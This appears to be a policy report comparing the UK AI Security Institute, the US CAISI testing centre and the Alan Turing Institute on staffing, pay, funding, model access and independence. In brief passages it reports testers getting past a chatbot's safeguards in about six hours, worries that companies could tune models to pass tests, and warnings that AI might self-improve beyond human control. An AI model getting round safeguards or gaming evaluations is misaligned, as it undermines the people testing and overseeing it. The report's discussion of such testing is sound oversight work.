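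The technical leadership also changed. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025, splitting each week between the institute and Downing Street. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons, stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The *Careers* page now lists Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director.

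Ilott and Beaumont both went to other government jobs, and Leung kept an advisory role, so these three moves do not fit the usual pattern of companies outbidding the state. Government took a director and half of a chief technology officer's time. Ministers can easily find AI expertise in an institute close to them, and the more they value its leaders, the more they will want them for other work. If Bitkom is right that the technical head and founding team attract everyone else, these moves could hurt recruitment even though the people involved remain in public service.

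Several employees have also gone on sick leave because of stress, according to a September 2026 Financial Times report summarised in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The Financial Times's sources blamed low morale and burnout on an intense schedule of testing unreleased models and on fear of what the models could do. One former employee thought that believing you work on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

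The report mentions "several" people out of more than 100, which doesn't show how common the distress is, and it describes similar distress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Still, the account suggests a weakness in relying on mission to make up for lower pay. People who join because the work feels urgent may find it hard to stop working, and companies' release dates largely determine how much testing they have to do. More funding for the institute could relieve the pressure if it paid for enough staff to rotate people off urgent tests. Raising salaries without reducing the workload would probably help less.

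### The quality of the work

The institute's published research is strong for such a young organisation. *Science*, one of the most selective journals, has published its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. The institute has also found that the best freely downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It funds outside research too, including 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended, which received £27 million from the institute and its partners.

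The institute's testers found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and in spring 2026 they took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model that April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. It released its findings within six days, and security experts cited them widely.

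OpenAI and Anthropic both said in documents released with their 2024 models o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the institute had tested the models before launch. These statements confirm that the institute had access and suggest that the companies took it seriously, but they do not show that the tests made either model safer. TIME reported that the institute often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Davies told the New York Times that companies do fix problems and report back, but outsiders have few ways to check this.

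According to TIME, Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out all risks, so the institute could identify dangers but could not certify a model as safe. Its finding of no significant new risks in Google's Gemini Ultra might therefore mean that the model was fairly safe or that the tests missed something.

This record is good evidence that the institute assembled a strong team, but weaker evidence about the team that remains, because much of it dates from before Leung stepped back in autumn 2026.

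### Access that other people control

The promises of access that Sunak obtained in 2023 were vague, and the details took months to settle. The government first asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted asking had been a mistake.

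A second worry was that companies would watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, companies agreed not to log the institute's tests on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type in classified information and used harmless substitutes instead. For example, a model that can give detailed advice on designing experiments with a safe virus can probably do the same for a dangerous one.

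These terms also restrict what the institute can offer researchers. Irving thought some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute had then. Researchers who want to study the inner workings of the most advanced models therefore have a scientific reason to join a company as well as a financial one.

In September 2026 the institute lost some of the access it had. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British until the US government had tested them. An American official said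 this was policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had refused access for the second time within a month.

De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By 12 October the AI minister had announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The interruption was short, but it makes access harder to use as a measure of quality, because the institute seems to have lost access in September because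 it belonged to a foreign government, not because its work was poor or its criticism too harsh.

### The case for staying inside government

Being part of government gives the institute influence that an outside body would struggle to match. In late November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement and that current safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham cited the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November and called for an international agreement. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

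The letter was one of several causes. A cyberattack had just disrupted the work and pensions ministry, and Burnham had been speaking to the heads of AI companies. Even so, few research institutes can write to a head of government and see a response within days. This gives researchers who want to affect policy a reason to work at the institute for £145,000.

The second benefit is access to secret knowledge. Judging whether a chatbot's advice on weapons is dangerous requires people who know how the weapons work, many of whom work for the intelligence agencies or the military. The institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and Transformer expected Beaumont's appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. An independent charity could obtain security clearances for some staff, but it would probably have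 to negotiate for cooperation that a government unit can get more easily.

### The case for separation

No statute protects the institute's remit. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth defended the change by saying that the institute had concentrated on security from the start, and Kyle insisted that its work would stay the same. That may be true for most of the staff, but a researcher who had joined to study bias would have learned that a minister could end that work without legislation.

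In July 2026 Burnham broke up the science ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, that such reorganisations take time and energy, create uncertainty for staff and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The move could also slow the institute's hiring, because the Civil Service Commission had granted the larger allowance of hiring exceptions to the old ministry, and fast recruitment now depends on the Cabinet Office having an equivalent. An institute with its own legal powers to hire and set pay would not have to secure them again whenever a prime minister reorganised the departments.

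The government also wants things from the companies the institute tests. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The October 2026 Budget package included up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for work on biological threats, according to techUK. These deals give ministers, who have authority over what the institute publishes, a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies, though they don't prove that anyone has softened a finding. The November letter became public because the prime minister asked for its publication, and a less convenient letter might have stayed private.

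Being inside government does not guarantee accountability to parliament either. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when MPs were away. His letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), gives only the committee's side, and the delay coincided with a change of director and department. A founding law could have set out the institute's duties to parliament.

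Parliament could make the institute more independent while leaving it in the Cabinet Office, by passing a law that fixed its remit, gave it control over hiring and pay, and protected its right to publish, subject to security review. Such a law would address the renaming, the reorganisation and the doubts about publication without cutting the institute off from the prime minister or the intelligence agencies. Parliament has already given statutory independence to ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research.

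Access is harder to secure by law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 2025. That month, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making the institute the regulator. A law could require testing before a model went on sale in Britain, which would make the institute less dependent on the companies' goodwill. But if the White House again asked American companies to withhold a model, they would face conflicting demands from the two governments, and they could satisfy both by releasing the model in Britain later.

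## The US centre for testing AI models

Like the British institute, the US centre has no founding law, but it has had far less money and less support from its government. President Biden's administration announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department.

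The centre's work has changed less than its name. Staff still test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists hacking, biology and chemical weapons as the focus. The centre now also compares American systems with those of rival countries and guards against foreign regulation of American technology. Its troubles have come mostly from how the government employed, funded and directed its staff.

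### A new staff that was easy to dismiss

New US civil servants serve a probationary period, usually one or two years, when agencies can easily dismiss them. On the first day of Trump's second term, in January 2025, the government's personnel office sent agencies a memo suggesting they consider firing probationary staff. Virtually everyone at the institute was on probation, as the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

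Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and Reich was roughly its fifth employee when he arrived from Stanford that April. Almost nobody had a full year's service when the memo went out. Any institute that hires its researchers as ordinary civil servants will have the same problem at the start, when it depends most on its founding team.

In February, Fortune (2025) cited reports that the government was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, and concluded that the institute was effectively finished. The mass dismissals did not extend to the institute. Ball wrote that the personnel office had revised its memo to clarify that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone, and in March Reich knew of nobody who had been forced out. Kelly and a few others had left by choice. Reich had returned to his own projects days before Trump took office, partly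 because he was unsure what would happen to the institute.

Even if nobody loses a job, this kind of uncertainty can make the researchers with the best outside offers more likely to leave than their colleagues, because they can leave most easily. It is unknown whether this happened in 2025, since neither Reich nor Ball compared the people who left with those who stayed.

Staff who have finished probation have more job security than those who haven't, but less than they used to. In June 2026 Trump removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers by executive order, according to the American Institute of Physics (2026). It is unclear whether any of them work at the centre, but job security does less to make up for lower pay if a president can remove it by order.

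### $10 million a year and a loan

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). It also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, bringing the total to about $15 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so the centre would lose a third of its money if the loan were not replaced. The British institute has roughly six to eight times as much, depending on whether the loan is counted.

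Opposition from AI companies does not explain the small budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, and Reich argued that the companies benefit from outside tests because they can then say they are not grading their own homework.

The centre's home page gives no staff count, but the budget allows an estimate. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price $10 million pays for 29 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for large amounts of computing or outside contracts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. If that refers to its 100 or so technical staff, the American centre has about 30. Researchers on loan could raise the number.

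ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, mentions departures but gives no number. In a team of 30, one or two people may hold all the expertise in a subject such as biological weapons, and the centre may have to stop testing for those risks if they leave.

### Federal pay and the ways around it

Most professional staff in the US government are paid on a scale called the General Schedule. Its top grade, GS-15, paid at most $195,200 in Washington in 2025, almost exactly the same as the British institute's £145,000 ceiling. The pay ceiling therefore cannot explain why the American centre is so much smaller. More likely reasons are its budget, slow federal hiring and the general rule that civil servants must be citizens.

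The ceiling is still low compared with pay at AI companies. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, estimates that new PhDs at these companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. If the cap is GS-15 pay, that is about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers. Researchers who test a company's models also cannot easily keep shares in it.

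NIST can create senior scientific posts that pay more than GS-15. It can also hire through the "excepted service", which is exempt from the usual competitive procedure, and use direct hiring, which skips much of the ranking of applicants. But federal pay scales still reach only around $250,000, 28% above the GS-15 maximum, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

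Borrowing researchers costs less. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some non-profits can lend staff to the government and keep paying them, as Stanford did with Reich. Other agencies can also lend employees, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements. The Institute for Progress considers these loans stopgaps that could not sustain even a small version of the centre.

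Loans can also raise doubts about whose interests the borrowed staff serve. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that an adviser in Biden's White House had used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Some people called this a conflict of interest. Critics could make a similar allegation about a testing centre if outside organisations paid its staff.

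Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre should recruit talented people for tours of duty, and that this would take more resources. Short stays require constant recruitment, and many people with the right experience work for the companies whose models the centre tests.

### Two directors in three months

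A recent case had shown that such a move could be risky. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. He was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted use of the company's technology.

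The Commerce Department gave a milder account, saying it had selected someone else while Burns was completing his entry formalities (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In both accounts, the government offered the post to a researcher with recent experience of frontier models and then withdrew the offer.

Having worked for an AI company did not always disqualify people. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning its models with human intentions, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. But anyone considering a temporary post there has to weigh giving up a salary, and perhaps selling shares, for a government job that might end within a week. That risk is greatest for people from a company that has fallen out with the president.

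Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Under Fall the centre expanded its testing agreements with companies, but in May the Commerce Department removed its web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

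In early November the centre still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was doing the job in addition to his own. If Fall's appointment was temporary, his resignation is less worrying than the long vacancy that followed. A part-time acting director has little time to recruit researchers and cannot promise what they will work on under a successor.

### The publication halt

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit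 at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, the directive followed growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

It is reasonable for the centre to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as how to defeat a model's safeguards, but it could still publish its main findings. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

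The halt was partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. The centre finished the assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at the time of its release. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

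The Associated Press nevertheless reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Officials may have made an exception for the GLM-5.2 assessment because the model is Chinese, or briefly lifted the halt. In late November the centre's home page still listed that assessment under news, so the centre had probably not released a newer one. If only foreign models were exempt, the centre could not tell the public about the American models that it can test before release.

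The halt makes the centre's jobs less attractive to researchers who would accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Outsiders have also lost one of their few ways to judge the centre's work. Transformer found that the companies' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. The centre may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is better evidence of quality. It runs to 21 pages, and the staff completed it 22 days after the model came out, so the centre could still produce detailed work quickly in July.

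### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts do not establish whether the three officials have moved.

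Supporters of the change hope it will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had little influence from inside the Commerce Department. It appears to have tested Mythos or Fable only days before the government used export controls against both Anthropic models in June. Transformer reported that the test results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer.

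Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The publication halt gives this fear some basis, since Cairncross helped to order it and would now supervise the centre's senior staff. Moving three people out of a team of about 30 would also leave junior researchers with fewer experienced colleagues.

White House involvement does not appear to have brought the centre more money so far. According to a Commerce official, about six months before the October report Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, they became involved around April. Since then the centre has lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish, and its funding was still $10 million a year in November. The two men did not necessarily cause all of this. Kratsios has publicly supported more resources, and CyberScoop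 reported in July that the White House was giving the centre's work a larger role in vetting models. The centre may therefore have gained influence that outsiders cannot yet see.

On this evidence, the harm to independence is better documented than the benefit. The British institute is also close to the head of government, but its warning about self-improving AI became public because the prime minister asked for it to be published. Control over publication and appointments seems to matter more than where the staff sit. Two of the reform proposals would give the centre direct access to the president's advisers without putting those advisers in charge of it.

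### Proposals to strengthen the centre

H.R. 9363, a House bill, would establish the centre in law. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, also tried to get the centre more money than the bill provides, and the administration has requested a funding increase through the ordinary budget. The Federation of American Scientists has published two plans that are more ambitious, one for an enlarged centre called "CAISI+" and one for a contractor-run National AI Laboratory.

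| Proposal | Money | Staff and pay | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20m a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | Up to 15 experts outside normal hiring and pay rules | Passed committee 29–0 in June 2026; no further action recorded by August |
| Obernolte's amendments | $100m a year | No limit on the number of experts | Withdrawn in June 2026; Obernolte still favoured about $100m in July |
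| Fiscal 2027 budget request | $28m for the year | No change | Before Congress in June 2026; the centre still had $10m a year in November |
| CAISI+ | $67m–$155m a year, plus $155m–$275m to set up | 80–150 technical staff, with special hiring powers | Think-tank proposal |
| National AI Laboratory | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a prototype | Contractor employs the staff | Think-tank proposal |

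#### What the House bill would change

The $20 million is twice the centre's yearly appropriation but only a third more than it had with the loan. It is also an authorisation, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could give less.

Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase and promised to work on the figure. Transformer's sources also gave a procedural reason, which was that House rules prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million.

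The bill's special hiring power could matter more than its money. The text put to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let the commerce secretary appoint 15 experts without following the usual rules on recruitment and pay. Their salaries could reach the vice president's official rate, a little under $300,000. That is about 50% more than the GS-15 maximum, but less than many new PhDs earn at AI companies. Fifteen experts would be half of a staff of 30, but a small minority at a centre with $100 million a year. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment as well.

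The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, argues that legal status and stable long-term funding would attract talent (reported in Beard, 2025, *National security think tank advocates for legislation to support research*). Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish or rename. It would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and take part in White House discussions of AI policy, while the centre stayed in NIST.

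However, the bill would not have prevented the most damaging events of 2026. The secretary would still choose the director, and nothing in the text restricts the director's removal. The director "may" publish assessments but would not have to, and could publish information from companies only with their consent. The law would expire after five years, although the bill authorises money for six. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on staffing gaps and ways to keep personnel, which could at least provide regular evidence on retention.

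The secretary could also study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there, but would not have to. Any such study would have to be shown to Congress. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting American business can conflict with a safety mission. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear expertise, but another reorganisation would unsettle staff who have already been through several.

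Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies, a job closer to regulation than to research. Transformer reported in July that disagreement over a clause overriding state AI laws had almost ended the bill's chances of passing in the current Congress.

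#### The budget request

The administration's request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million ($10 million in other accounts) to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). By the Institute for Progress's calculations, that would cover basic tests and standards, at $26 million, but not everything in the administration's AI plan, at $84 million.

The same request that would give the centre more money would cut NIST's total funding from $1.18 billion, excluding projects that members of Congress had added, to $854 million. It would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14%, and the House's draft would cut that funding by slightly more. The centre relies on NIST for administration and some of its expertise, so weaker support could offset part of its gain.

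#### A larger centre or a separate laboratory

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the CAISI+ plan. Most of the set-up cost would go towards computing facilities secure enough to hold companies' model weights and secret data on weapons. Researchers could then examine models' inner workings without joining a company, an opportunity the British institute has struggled to offer. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to send urgent warnings directly.

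The plan also includes a check on quality that H.R. 9363 lacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would assess its scientific rigour. These reviews could detect a decline in quality that doesn't show up in headcount or turnover, if the reviewers could see the classified work.

Because a contractor would run the National AI Laboratory, it would avoid civil service pay and hiring rules altogether. The federation expects the freedom to do fundamental, publishable research to attract people who would never join the civil service. It notes that many senior company researchers have sought university posts despite much lower pay. A full-sized laboratory might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, a contractor-run centre with about 700 staff and a $130 million annual budget.

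Having a contractor run the laboratory would not remove political control, since the Commerce Department would set its goals and Congress would fund it. The federation acknowledges that closer oversight of the Energy Department's laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement. The government could also write a contract that keeps results secret. The federation's recruiting argument holds only if the laboratory's founding terms include the right to publish.

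Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months from announcement to opening, so a new laboratory announced at the end of 2026 would not start work until mid-2028. Until then the government would depend on the existing centre, and a new laboratory with better pay would be an obvious place for that centre's best researchers to go.

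## The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is publicly funded but sits outside the civil service. It is a charity with its own board, and in 2024 it received a five-year core grant of £100 million. It mostly does applied research, such as weather forecasting, and testing frontier models is not its purpose. But it has had the legal independence and multi-year funding that reformers want for the testing institutes in London and Washington. Even so, official reviewers have twice told it to change, staff have declared no confidence in its leaders, and a minister has pushed it towards defence work.

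### Founders with vetoes

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded the institute in March 2015 together with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds science. Each founder appointed a trustee. Under the founding agreement, the trustees took part in operational decisions and each had a veto.

An independent panel examined this arrangement in 2023. Its report, EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), found that the vetoes had slowed decisions and made change difficult, and that the board risked over-representing the founding universities. Those universities had by then stopped contributing core funding, but each could still block decisions. A founder could veto a project it disliked or stop managers from closing one it wanted to keep.

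Outside funders shaped the research too. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), EPSRC's main grant was £10 million in 2023–24, plus £5 million for environmental work, out of a total income of £44.2 million. Much of the rest came from partners that paid for particular research, including the intelligence agencies, the drug company Roche and the Lloyd's Register Foundation. EPSRC had been paying its core grant one year at a time, which the panel said had kept the institute from planning ahead. This gave the institute good reason to accept whatever work outsiders would fund, and in five years it worked on several hundred projects.

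### Researchers on loan

Many of the institute's researchers belong to universities. Some are academics on loan (secondment), often part-time, and others are fellows or PhD students. The institute also pays universities and other bodies to do research. These payments came to £14.6 million in 2024–25, a quarter of its spending.

Borrowing professors from universities makes recruitment easier, because they keep their permanent jobs and don't need a salary that matches what companies pay. However, the university still controls their promotion, so its priorities are likely to come first, and they take their expertise with them when the loan ends. The 2023 panel could not tell what balance the institute wanted between permanent staff and temporary visitors. Some outsiders told the panel that a single university could have done the same research, though others disagreed.

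Splitting staff time between projects also made the institute harder to audit. Staff did not complete timesheets consistently, so auditors could not rely on the costs it had charged for people who worked on more than one project. They gave the institute a rating of "limited assurance".

The institute has since employed more scientists of its own, but its pay is modest. In October 2026, its advertisement *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a permanent post. The AI Security Institute pays up to £145,000, even though it is part of a ministry. The Turing Institute's trustees can set their own pay policy, but that freedom is of little use without the money for higher salaries.

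### The price of a five-year grant

The panel wanted the institute to receive at least £15 million a year in core funding for at least five years, so that it could recruit and keep good staff. The panel set four conditions: a new constitution, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a financial plan. It could not tell from the institute's documents how the existing core funding had been spent.

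The institute changed its constitution in February 2024. Universities can now only nominate candidates for trustee, and the board chooses among them. The board must have at least as many independent trustees as university and funder trustees combined, and an independent chair has the casting vote. EPSRC awarded the £100 million that May, with £18 million for the first year, rising to £22 million in 2028–29. The first instalment made up a little over a third of the institute's income. *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, a statement from EPSRC's parent body, UKRI, said the money would support work in health, the environment, and defence and national security.

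Managers then reviewed more than 100 projects in 2024–25 and closed, spun out or completed 78 of them. Jean Innes, the chief executive since 2023, wrote that the closures did not reflect the quality of the work. She wrote that the institute had learned from its first ten years that it had to concentrate on fewer projects with more potential.

Many staff had lost faith in the people making these choices. BusinessCloud reports that more than 180 signed a letter in early 2024 criticising the lack of women among senior leaders, after the institute gave four top jobs to men. Later that year 93 of the institute's about 435 employees, roughly a fifth, sent the board a letter of no confidence, which also complained about governance, strategy and expected redundancies.

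Closing good projects could lead the strongest researchers to leave first, but the annual report does not give exit rates, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### The minister's letter

In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. Kyle wanted the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain can control for itself, and to have a leadership team that reflected this focus (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). He wrote that existing work outside defence "would need to be reoriented", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

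That month the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the government to dismantle and rebuild the institute. It accused the institute of spreading itself too thin and ignoring defence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025). But the subsidiary that runs the defence and security programme brought in £14.4 million in 2024–25, or 29% of the institute's income, according to the accounts.

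In August staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute could collapse and said that Kyle had threatened its funding, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that Innes and Gurr published a reply on 15 August agreeing to "step up" defence work.

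Innes resigned on 27 August, according to the annual report, and announced her departure on 4 September. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reports that leaders then told staff that health and environmental research might continue with money from outside government, but later said that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. By late October the institute had commissioned a former air commodore to advise its board on defence, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

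The Charity Commission closed its case in March 2026 after giving the trustees regulatory advice, according to AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review significant changes ordered*. Gurr left at the start of April to become permanent chair of the competition regulator. The new chief executive, George Williamson, had worked on national security in government, according to JawaPos' *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), which was based on a Guardian article.

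That April the funder published a second independent review. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. UKRI asked for a plan by September, which independent assessors would judge. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress".

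### How good the research was

Both reviews praised the institute's science, so it is not an obvious case of mediocrity. The 2023 panel was particularly impressed by the institute's research engineers, who build software for scientific projects and have expertise that few universities or companies could match. The panel also praised an air traffic control project. In 2025 that project was still working towards trials in which an AI system would shadow human controllers.

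In its report, the institute highlights Aardvark, a weather forecasting system described in the journal *Nature*. Aardvark uses a single AI model, which can run on a desktop computer, to replace the series of programs that conventionally turn observations into forecasts. According to the institute, it is as accurate globally as the main American forecasting system while using only about 10% of the available data. Another team built more than 3,800 digital replicas of patients' hearts to study how age, sex and obesity affect the heart's electrical properties.

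These are good results, but it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed to them. Researchers at Cambridge developed Aardvark with the institute's support, and the heart team worked with two London universities. Some of this work might have happened without a national institute. The institute also chose the five "jewels in the crown" that it presented to the 2023 panel, so they are weak evidence of what its typical project is like.

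Critics complained mainly about work the institute was not doing. Even an institute that publishes excellent papers can be poor at the work its government most wants done. The Centre for British Progress said the Turing Institute had fallen behind the global frontier of AI research. In 2023, when ministers wanted a team to examine frontier models, they created a new taskforce instead of giving the job to their national AI institute. Some officials told the panel that the institute could not always respond as quickly as they needed.

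### Competing explanations

*Spread of effort* is the most widely supported explanation, accepted by the institute, its funder and its critics. In 2024–25 the institute had an average of 144 employees in science and innovation and began the year with more than 100 projects, so there were fewer than one and a half of them per project, although support staff and university researchers also worked on the projects. Vetoes, annual grants and reliance on outside partners contributed to the spread by making it harder for the institute to concentrate its effort.

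*University interests* explain part of the institute's problems. The founding universities received 31% of the money the institute awarded to other institutions in 2023–24 and 25% the following year, which suggests they did not use the board mainly to fund themselves. Exeter, which was not a founder, received the largest sum in 2024–25. These figures do not cover the early years, and a few large awards can distort them. The vetoes are stronger evidence that the governance was at fault. Managers closed 78 projects in the year after the vetoes ended, though EPSRC was also demanding a narrower programme at the time.

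*Weak leadership* is harder to assess. Innes arrived in 2023, so she inherited most of the problems the panel described. The panel expressed confidence in her and Gurr, but leadership became unstable. Nine people served on the executive team between April 2024 and August 2025, and four of them left or resigned, including a chief technology officer who stayed seven months and an interim finance director. The institute was again advertising for a chief technology officer in September 2026. This turnover could have damaged the reforms or resulted from them.

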